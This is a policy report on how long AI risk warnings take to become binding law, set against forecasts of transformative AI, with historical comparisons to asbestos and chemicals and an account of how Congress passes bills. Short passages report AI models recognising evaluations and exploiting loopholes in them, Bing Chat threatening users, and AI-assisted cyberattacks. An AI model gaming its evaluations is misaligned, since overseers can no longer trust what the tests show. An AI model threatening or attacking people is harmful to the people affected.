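# How long AI risk warnings take to become binding rules, and whether that is fast enough

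## What counts as a warning, a binding action and a deadline

Researchers, companies and government bodies are publishing a growing amount of evidence that advanced AI systems could cause severe harm. Evidence alone does not create a legal obligation. That takes a legislature, a regulator, a court or a treaty, and each works at a different pace. Some forecasters expect AI that could transform economies and societies within two to four years, between late 2028 and late 2030. Whether binding rules can be made in time depends on how long each step from evidence to obligation takes and how reliable the forecasts are.

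On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulation of the network of a company with sensitive commercial research. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting an attack, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do to a well-defended firm. AISI still called it "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models did original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

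The finding gave OpenAI no new legal duty. AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, and its directors had written to the prime minister only days earlier (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Andy Burnham took up the letter on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and said he wanted a G20 compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027 (The Straits Times (2026), in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The leaders' summit falls in November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for it. Even if the leaders sign a compact there, governments would probably have to write it into domestic law before a company had to obey it. The ordinary domestic route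 requires ministers to decide that the problem needs a law, officials to draft it, Parliament to pass it, and a regulator to have powers and a start date.

A warning is a finding, incident or expert statement indicating that an AI system could cause severe harm. AISI's test result is one kind, and statements from insiders are another. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who see a fast-widening gap between the power of AI and human control of it. Incidents differ from findings and statements because nobody has to argue that they are possible. Burnham cited evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack that forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline in November. Such an incident becomes a warning shot if it alerts the public or officials to a larger future danger.

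### Three lags and an effect time

Policy latency is the time from the first credible warning to the date on which a binding duty applies. It has three parts:

policy latency = recognition lag + decision lag + implementation lag

The recognition lag is the time from a finding until officials accept it as a problem that needs action. The decision lag is the time from that acceptance until a law, rule, order or treaty is adopted. The implementation lag is the time from adoption until a duty applies and someone can enforce it.

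This division comes from economics. In a 1948 paper on attempts to steady the business cycle, Milton Friedman distinguished the time governments take to recognise a need for action, the time they take to act, and the time the action takes to work. Economists later called the delays before a policy starts the "inside lag" and the delay between the policy and its results the "outside lag". All three parts of policy latency belong to the inside lag. The relative length of the two lags varies a good deal by field. A central bank can change its interest rate in an afternoon and then wait a year or more for prices to respond, while a parliament may spend years on the inside lag alone.

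This report uses "effect time" for the outside lag, which is the time between a measure becoming binding and the risk falling. It may be long. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a rule that caps the monthly chance of an AI catastrophe. In the paper's scenario, the risk from the most capable model would be about 57 times the cap if nobody had done safety research to reduce it. Lowering the risk to the cap takes almost six halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all of its computing power into safety research, so compliance takes at least 17.2 months. These numbers rest on other forecasters' judgments, and Gan says that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. But they illustrate how a rule can be in force for more than a year before it provides the intended protection.

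*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) applies a similar scheme to robots. It separates the time it takes to see what the machines are doing, the time institutions take to respond, and the time help takes to reach affected workers. In Liu's account, opening a formal regulatory review can end the lag, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not. Policy latency is a stricter measure because it does not end until the review produces a binding rule.

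The measure depends on its starting point. Burnham's remarks came within days of AISI's letter, which makes recognition look almost instant. But the governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had already named cybersecurity among the risks of the most advanced AI, according to the second International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). If Bletchley counts as recognition, then recognition came three years ago and most of the time since belongs to the decision lag. Anyone who compares latencies across risks has to state which warning they counted from.

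### Binding and voluntary measures

A measure is binding if it carries legal penalties for those who break it. The European Union's AI Act is binding because it sets duties for AI systems according to their risk and lets authorities fine companies that breach them. However, some of these duties take effect well after the law's adoption. According to Liu's summary of the amended text, the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, but central requirements for high-risk systems start only on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

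The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers some of the same subjects but is not binding. It guides organisations in identifying and managing AI risks, and Liu notes that it has no mandatory disclosure and no enforcement. The White House accord that technology companies signed in September 2026 is not legally binding either, although thezvi, in *AI #188*, records that it was described as "morally binding".

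Companies' own safety policies are also voluntary, however strict their wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the company's policy since its previous report, including updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both updates, but it could make them on its own authority, whereas a company cannot change a statute by itself.

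The one advantage of voluntary measures is speed. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, while only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements. AISI plans to follow its letter with draft standards within weeks, and Inc. Russia (2026) reports that these too will be voluntary. A promise can cut risk for as long as the company keeps it, but the company may break it if keeping it means falling behind a rival, which is when a legal penalty would matter most.

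### Where the two-to-four-year deadline comes from

The deadline is the date after which a measure could no longer prevent the harm. People often equate it with the arrival of transformative AI, a loose term for systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach narrower milestones, and much of the confusion about AI timelines comes from mixing these up.

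The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Until November 2026, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. Both dates closely match the two-to-four-year range.

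The group changed its forecast again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November. They forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Their main reason was a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had raised the pace of progress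 to 1.7 times its historical rate. They reran their forecasting model and kept only the simulated futures that matched this figure. The median date in those futures was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

These dates are uncertain. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, such a pace by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. The February date therefore comes from the far tail of a model that had just failed, for reasons the forecasters could not firmly identify. The underlying evidence is also limited. METR's finding concerns one company's progress on "well specified tasks", and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions redactions by Anthropic and disagreements within METR's team.

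The group has moved its dates both later and earlier. At the end of December 2025 it pushed them back, putting superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates slightly earlier and admitted "huge weaknesses" in their older method. That method extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would amount to full automation. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below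 50%.

Other forecasts give dates for different events. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is a company goal and should not count as an independent prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives one well-informed writer's odds.

| Forecast | What it dates | Date | Condition or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
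| OpenAI, as reported by The Indian Express | AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 | Company target |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | AI that replaces a company's human software engineers | Mid-2028 | Kokotajlo's median, before METR's study |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025, as reported by The Independent | Superintelligence | 2034 | The group has since moved to earlier dates |
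| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | One writer's judgment |
| thezvi, November 2026 | AI that can fully automate AI research | Under 50% in 2027 | Would be surprised if nothing close to it exists by the end of 2028 without a slowdown |

The deadline is therefore disputed. Astral Codex Ten gives a one-in-four chance that AI able to do most knowledge work will not exist by 2045. Definitions explain only part of the spread between forecasts, since automating most desk jobs probably takes more than automating AI research. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone is at least roughly comparable to the one in Astral Codex Ten, yet the group gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while Astral Codex Ten reaches even odds only by 2034. They probably disagree about whether AI that speeds up AI research will set off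 a rapid chain of further gains. Bengio and colleagues treat a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030.

### Why the useful deadline may come sooner, or later

A rule against losing control of AI has to work before the most dangerous system exists, because the danger builds as AI approaches that point. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates it would take 18 months at full speed to get from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the project's worked example, the chance of catastrophe over that period is 75%. A pause near the end cannot undo the risk already taken. Kokotajlo's April median for the Automated Coder is mid-2028, so the period would last until about the end of 2029, and a rule meant to govern all of it would have to be working by mid-2028.

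Secrecy can bring the date forward further. According to Inc. Russia's report on AISI's letter, AI companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. The Indian Express describes three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased when METR reported. A duty that starts at public release would not cover that period. Outsiders would also learn of the danger late, which lengthens the recognition lag. A rule that binds American companies would also do little about a stolen copy. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

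thezvi separates the date on which a given AI exists from the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and considers it realistic but unlikely that this point falls in 2027. Some harms have no such point. Burnham said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A rule that arrives in 2029 would be too late for those attacks and could still prevent later ones.

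A later deadline changes the answer for slow-moving law. Suppose a warning from December 2026 takes five years to become a binding duty, and the duty takes another year to work. Protection then arrives in December 2032. That is at least two years too late for a deadline between 2028 and 2030, and 12 years early for one in 2045. (Counting back from the deadline in the same way gives the latest useful date for a warning.)

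More time also affects how much evidence governments should wait for. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. If the deadline is in the 2040s, a government can spend several years on better tests and still legislate in time, but if the November forecast is right, it has to decide largely on the evidence it already has.

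## From a finding to official recognition of a risk

Before a government can decide what to do about a risk, someone must produce evidence of it, other researchers must repeat the result, an expert or official body must combine the findings, and someone with the power to act must accept the conclusion. The recognition lag is the time these four steps take. Hazardous materials and chemicals have a long record of such lags, and the record for asbestos covers a century.

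### Asbestos from 1898 to 1999

Companies began mining asbestos in Canada in 1879. Nineteen years later Lucy Deane, one of the first women to work as a factory inspector in Britain, warned that the dust injured workers' lungs. Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos* that a government medical inspector had put the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles. Deane knew that comparative death rates would give convincing proof, but wrote that inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them.

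For three decades nobody studied the health of asbestos workers systematically. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had spent 14 years in an asbestos factory. The man said everyone working in his room when he arrived had since died, most at around 30. The inquiry did not check his claim. It left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, possibly because Murray had added that factories now took more care over the dust. In the same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. Britain's Factory Department looked into the matter again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to go further. But by 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. They presumably acted on reasonable suspicion because waiting for proof would have lost them money.

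More deaths and several medical papers in the 1920s led the British government to order a full inquiry. Its investigators examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them and in 66% of those with 20 or more years in the job. They reported in 1930, and Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931. Official recognition of the risk had taken about 32 years, and the decision to regulate took about one more. The regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

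By then doctors had begun to suspect that asbestos also caused cancer. Each disease had its own recognition lag.

| | Asbestosis | Lung cancer | Mesothelioma (cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early published warning | 1898 | 1935 | 1960 |
| Strong evidence of the link | 1930 | 1955 | 1964 |
| British government's response | Dust rules and compensation, 1931 | Compensation, about 1985, only for people who also had asbestosis | Ban on all asbestos, adopted in 1998 and in force in 1999 |
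| Years from warning to response | 33 | About 50 | 38 |

The main obstacles to recognizing lung cancer as a risk of asbestos were disputes over causation and a company's control of the evidence. Turner Brothers, a large asbestos manufacturer, had run three in-house investigations and found nothing, though the company doctor admitted he knew no statistics. It then asked an independent epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to study its workers. Doll found that those exposed for 20 years or more had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955.

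German authorities had accepted the same link in 1938 and made the disease eligible for compensation in 1943. Their task was easier because lung cancer was still rare enough for asbestos cases to stand out. Smoking later made lung cancer common, so authorities that waited found the effect of asbestos harder to isolate.

For mesothelioma, by contrast, the American doctor Irving Selikoff used trade union records because he could not get company records. Most experts accepted the disease's link to asbestos by 1964, only four years after a South African team published the first strong evidence. Britain tightened its exposure limits in the 1980s but did not ban asbestos until 1998, so most of the delay came after recognition. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

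Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. By the time a study could show the effects of a given dust level, factories had lowered the level, and their owners could say that the new conditions were safe, which nobody could refute for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna".

### How typical the slow cases are

Asbestos is one of 14 cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a study of how governments had handled hazards over the previous century. The agency chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood well enough to judge the response. For each case, it asked contributors when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators did about it. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that the gap between identifying a problem and acting on it effectively was often many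 years or decades, and sometimes more than a century.

Some gaps were much shorter. In 1974 scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned them from aerosols in 1977. During a cholera outbreak in London in 1854, John Snow recommended on 7 September that the authorities disable a contaminated water pump, and they removed its handle the next day. Most relevant experts still rejected his theory that dirty water spread the disease, but if he had been wrong, removing the handle would have done little more than annoy the neighbours.

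The collection has a strong selection bias. All 14 cases are what the agency calls "false negatives", hazards that governments treated as harmless until evidence of damage emerged. Their average delay therefore cannot be used to estimate the delay after an ordinary warning. Many of the authors had also taken part in the events. Greenberg, for example, had helped set up the first register of asbestos mesothelioma cases. The second volume, published in 2013, added 20 cases and, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*, again examined danger signals that had gone unheeded.

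For the first volume, the agency invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received none that it considered robust. In the second volume's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met this standard. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

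Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, which is more than their count can support. The 88 cases came largely from a few critics' books, so four false alarms in 88 is not the error rate of precautionary rules in general. Their definition of a false alarm is also hard to meet, since it requires strong evidence that something is harmless. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. And the count leaves out rules that were too strict for a real but small risk. It does show that many of the critics' favourite examples were poor.

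In one of the four false alarms, officials recognised the risk and acted on it within months of the first finding. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. Every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic, so by March most members of the government's vaccine committee wanted to immunise the whole country. One member suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the danger was clearer. President Gerald Ford chose mass vaccination. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, and the programme itself caused some deaths.

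### Who learns of the danger first

The companies that make a product often know of its dangers before anyone else. Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson (2026), in *How the uneven and sequential production of chemical knowledge shapes chemical regulation*, attribute this to incentives. A company needs safety data early to run its factories, limit its liability and get permission to sell. Academics usually study a product later, once its harm is visible enough to attract funding and publication. Regulators meanwhile rely on the company's safety data because it is available and in the format they require. Their first decisions therefore rest on studies that the company chose and designed, and often keeps confidential.

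PFAS, the persistent chemicals used in non-stick pans and firefighting foam, followed this pattern. Company studies found harm to animals and workers in the 1960s and 1970s, but independent research grew quickly only after lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny in the early 2000s. Coria and her co-authors offer a conceptual framework with two illustrations, but do not estimate how many years the order of discovery adds to the lag. Their framework does explain why more research can fail to help when the research that would change a regulator's mind starts after the decision.

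It also predicts that no one will study some chemicals, because neither industry nor academia has a reason to study one that promises little profit and that nobody expects to do much harm. Grandjean, in *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, found a similar gap. He searched 78 journals for articles from 2000 to 2009 on 13 widely produced chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered most in need of data. He found 352 links to articles for all 13 combined, with none for five of them, compared with 8,926 for lead, whose dangers were already well known.

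People can easily mistake a lack of research for evidence of safety. British officials identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, and their early policy assumed that cows did not pass it to their calves. Research to test this assumption began only in 1989 and eventually showed it was wrong. Through these years the government cited the absence of evidence of harm, although nobody was looking for such evidence. An expert committee warned in the 1960s that giving antibiotics to livestock could lead to resistance, but researchers did not follow up on its concerns until the 1990s.

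The European Union has tried to correct part of this problem. Since 2021, companies and laboratories have had to tell the EU's food safety authority in advance about studies they commission for an application. If a company later leaves out a study without a good reason, the authority can reject the application or delay it by six months. This makes it harder to hide an unfavorable result. Coria and colleagues caution that nobody has shown yet whether the rule makes the evidence more complete across many applications.

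### The evidence dilemma and its ancestor

The International AI Safety Report is the main international attempt to draw together findings on AI risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments still have to decide how to act on its findings. Some researchers want their own field to do more of the work of drawing findings together. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues for giving this job to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences.

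The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe arises because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed, and governments that wait for more test results may find each one less informative.

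David Collingridge described an older version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues warn that rules can become entrenched too.

Harris, in *Environmental Policy Making*, shows how companies can make the problem worse. In the late 1970s American car makers planned to switch a quarter of their passenger cars to diesel. Laboratory tests suggested that diesel exhaust could cause cancer, but solid human studies were about five years away. Converting enough production for diesels to reach 18% of new car sales by 1990 would have cost $3–4 billion. Every year that the EPA waited, the companies could spend more of that money. This would make strict limits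 harder to impose, which gave the companies a reason to invest quickly. The EPA set a moderate emission limit without waiting for the human studies. The demand for diesel cars then failed to appear, which gave the agency more time.

Harris's remedy is small, early steps that are easy to reverse and also produce information. That makes sense where a government can correct its mistakes. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) uses reversibility to argue for precaution more broadly. If an alarm proves false, the government can cancel the measure and society has lost some time and money, whereas some damage is permanent. But measures can also be hard to cancel, because officials and companies build careers and investments around them. The agency's argument is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks and for rules with an expiry date.

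### How much evidence AI policy should wait for

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" measures only against risks that meet a high standard of evidence. They asked for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do without it. They also wanted policymakers to plan in advance which policies to adopt under different future conditions. The case for this approach is that a costly rule based on a mistaken theory does harm of its own, and that forecasts about unprecedented systems have no track record to check them against.

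Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence favours whichever risks are easiest to study and whichever facts companies choose to release. When Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Harms that have never happened leave no data. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers to discount the warnings.

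Casper and his co-authors also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests spent decades asking for more evidence to delay regulation, and that some statements about AI sound much the same. They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. The undisclosed affiliations are a good reason to read the article critically, but they do not make its standard of evidence wrong. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because people who asked for more evidence about swine flu in 1976 were right, and officials at the time could not know which precedent they were repeating.

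Casper and colleagues want the first AI rules to produce evidence, and they set out 15 regulatory goals for identifying and studying risks. This brings the two sides closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors had also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though without saying how regulators should bring them about. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and 19 others argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence. He and Casper both belong to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

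In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) provided an expert synthesis less than nine months later.

The standard of evidence for expensive measures, such as a limit on training, remains in dispute. A duty to report incidents is easy to defend under either view, because it costs little and provides useful information even if the danger isn't real. A halt to training could cost a great deal and needs a stronger case. The law does not always require scientific consensus to justify such measures. In 2001, when Canada challenged France's asbestos ban, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that governments may rely on respected minority opinion when they protect health.

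The evidence-first sequence that Casper and colleagues propose may need two rounds of lawmaking, one to oblige companies to reveal what they know and another to respond to what they reveal. If the deadline is two years away, the first round could use up all the time. A government that takes forecasts that short seriously would have to decide in the first law what happens if the evidence confirms the risk.

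### Whether AI risks win recognition faster

The time to official recognition depends on which warning we count from. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that people might lose control of machines that learn, 63 years before governments met at Bletchley Park. But Wiener was reasoning about future machines, while Deane had seen injured workers. A fairer starting point for cyber risks is February 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 authors, warned that AI would make attacks cheaper and easier to scale. Recognition came at Bletchley less than six years later, compared with about 32 years for asbestosis.

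One reason is that evidence of AI risks arrives sooner. Asbestos researchers had to wait decades for workers to fall ill, whereas AISI built and ran its hardest cyberattack test in months. Governments also pay people to look for dangerous AI capabilities before anyone is hurt, while Britain did not pay anyone to investigate asbestos until 30 years after Deane's warning.

Some AI companies have also reversed the burden of proof, at least for certain risks, whereas the inquiry of 1906 treated a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

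AI shares other features with the chemical cases. AI companies hold the unreleased models and internal records, much as asbestos manufacturers held the medical files, and outside evaluators see only what the companies show them. The latency lacuna also exists for AI, though it is shorter. The European Environment Agency noted in 2013 that a technology has often changed by the time evidence confirms its harm, so people assume the new version is safe. An AI developer can replace a model within months and say that it has fixed the fault. If evaluating the next model takes just as long, the official evidence will always describe a system that is no longer the most capable.

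Recognition in one country may also do little in another. Germany and Britain had much the same medical literature on asbestos and lung cancer, but accepted the link more than 40 years apart. Britain's prime minister can accept a warning about an American company's model within days but still have limited power over how that company trains the next one.

Since Bletchley, AI risk has looked more like mesothelioma after 1964 than asbestosis before 1930. Many officials accept that the risk exists, even if they disagree about its size. Most experts agreed within four years that asbestos causes mesothelioma, but Britain then took another 34 years to ban asbestos.

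## How long legislatures take to pass a law

Britain's long delay in banning asbestos was mostly decision lag. The US Congress is the most important legislature for AI because many of the companies that train the strongest models are American. Far more people in Congress can stop a bill than can speed one up, and all unfinished bills are discarded every two years. Some American states have moved faster, though they gave up much of what their first bills contained.

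### The route through Congress

Only a member of the House or the Senate can introduce a bill, usually after the chamber's lawyers have helped draft it. The chamber then sends the bill to the committee responsible for its subject. Each committee receives far more bills than it can study, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the chair decides which ones get formal attention. A bill the chair picks may get a hearing, where witnesses discuss it, and then a markup, where members amend it and vote on whether to recommend it to the full chamber.

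Leaders of the majority party generally decide which bills reach the House floor. The House passes most of these under a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, forbids amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. A contested bill usually needs a special rule first, and can then pass by a simple majority. The Senate has no such shortcut, so unless all senators agree to a time limit, ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes and several days.

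Both chambers of Congress have to pass identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. President Biden vetoed 13 measures during the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025, and Congress overrode none of them.

If a bill has not completed this route when the two-year Congress ends, it lapses, even if one chamber has passed it. The sponsor has to reintroduce it and start over. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so any federal AI bill still pending in December 2026 will have only weeks left to pass.

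Most bills fail in committee. In the 2023–2025 Congress, committees recommended about one in 12 of the bills that members of their own chamber had introduced. Many bills also stall after passing one chamber. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) tracks the bills that the House sent to the Senate between 2017 and 2023, more than 700 in each Congress. In every Congress, 28% became laws in their own right, 56–61% got no Senate action, and only 2–5% failed on the Senate floor. The 60-vote requirement may stop more bills than those floor failures, because Senate leaders have little reason to spend floor time on a bill that they expect to fall short.

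### The odds of passing and the usual time

Members introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions in the 2023–2025 Congress, and 274 (1.7%) became law, according to the official totals in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026).

The figure makes a serious bill's chances look worse than they are, because senators and representatives often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, and many bills exist mainly to make a point. One congressman introduced 521 funding bills on a single day, none of which went any further. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) ranks Gary Peters as the most effective senator of that Congress. Of the 152 bills he introduced, 15 became law and Congress included the substance of ten more in other laws, a success rate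 of about one in six. Few sponsors of an AI bill will have both of Peters's advantages. He chaired a committee, and 13 of his 15 enacted bills had a Republican co-sponsor; the other two named post offices.

Congress now often passes bills by folding them into larger ones. Among Senate bills that got past committee, the number that became law this way rose from 36 in the 2017–2019 Congress to 102 in the 2021–2023 Congress. The larger bill is often the annual defence authorisation act. At least one AI bill, the AI ACCORD Act of 2024, became law as part of a larger package. This route suits proposals that face little opposition. By contrast, the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget package, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

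The usual time for a successful bill is harder to establish. For the first 25 laws of the 2023–2025 Congress, the median time from introduction to signature was 142 days, based on dates in the Congressional Record. One emergency spending bill took less than a day. But early laws are a poor sample, because a law signed in the first year of a Congress cannot have taken more than a year. Of the 274 bills that became law, 240 did so in the second year or the first days of January 2025, and about 150 of these, judging by their bill numbers, had been introduced in the first year.

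Many bills also pass only in the last weeks of a Congress. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) put the total at 106 laws in late October 2024, so roughly 60% of the 118th Congress's laws came in about its last ten weeks. A successful bill may therefore take anywhere from a few months to almost two years, and may spend much of that time waiting.

Congress also passes fewer laws than it used to. The average fell from about 828 laws per Congress in the 1950s to 355 over the last five full Congresses before 2023, although laws have become much longer. The current Congress had passed 101 laws in its first 534 days, by Legis1's count.

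### What 664 days means

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led study, examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI whose latest major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. Several of the enacted documents took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, and the longest example took 664 days.

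That example is weak evidence of how Congress would treat an AI safety law. It is one section of a flood-forecasting act and sets up a hydrology research fellowship at the National Weather Service, with AI as one possible research topic. The next longest, at 445 days, created AI training for federal procurement staff. Another, at 435 days, dealt with changes to systems and processes for countering human trafficking. None of the three put a safety duty on an AI developer. They probably spent most of their time waiting for Congress to act rather than facing opposition, and a bill that powerful companies opposed would face both.

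The study gives no average because it was not meant to measure delay. An average would also be misleading, because a bill lapses after about two years, and 664 days is already close to the longest a successful bill can take. It would also leave out bills that fail, and if a proposal failed in one Congress and passed in the next, it would count only the second attempt.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images when the person shown asks. The law firm Orrick's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* (2025) calls it the first significant bipartisan federal law to give basic protection against this kind of abuse.

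Journalists first reported on AI-made pornography of celebrities in December 2017. In 2022 Congress gave people a right to sue over intimate images published without their consent. The text did not explicitly cover altered images, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether the right extends to them. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, and the Senate passed it without opposition that December. House leaders then added it to a year-end spending package, but the package collapsed and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

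Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill on 16 January 2025. On 13 February the Senate removed it from committee by unanimous consent and passed it, according to Bill Sponsor's log (2025). The House passed it after ten weeks, on 28 April, by 409 votes to 2, as recorded in LegisLetter's *S. 146*. President Trump signed it on 19 May. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) says that the criminal ban applied at once, while platforms had a year to set up their removal process.

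The time this took depends on where the count begins and ends:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Second introduction, January 2025 | Signature, May 2025 | 4 months |
| First introduction, June 2024 | Signature, May 2025 | 11 months |
| First introduction, June 2024 | Platforms' duty to remove images, May 2026 | 23 months |
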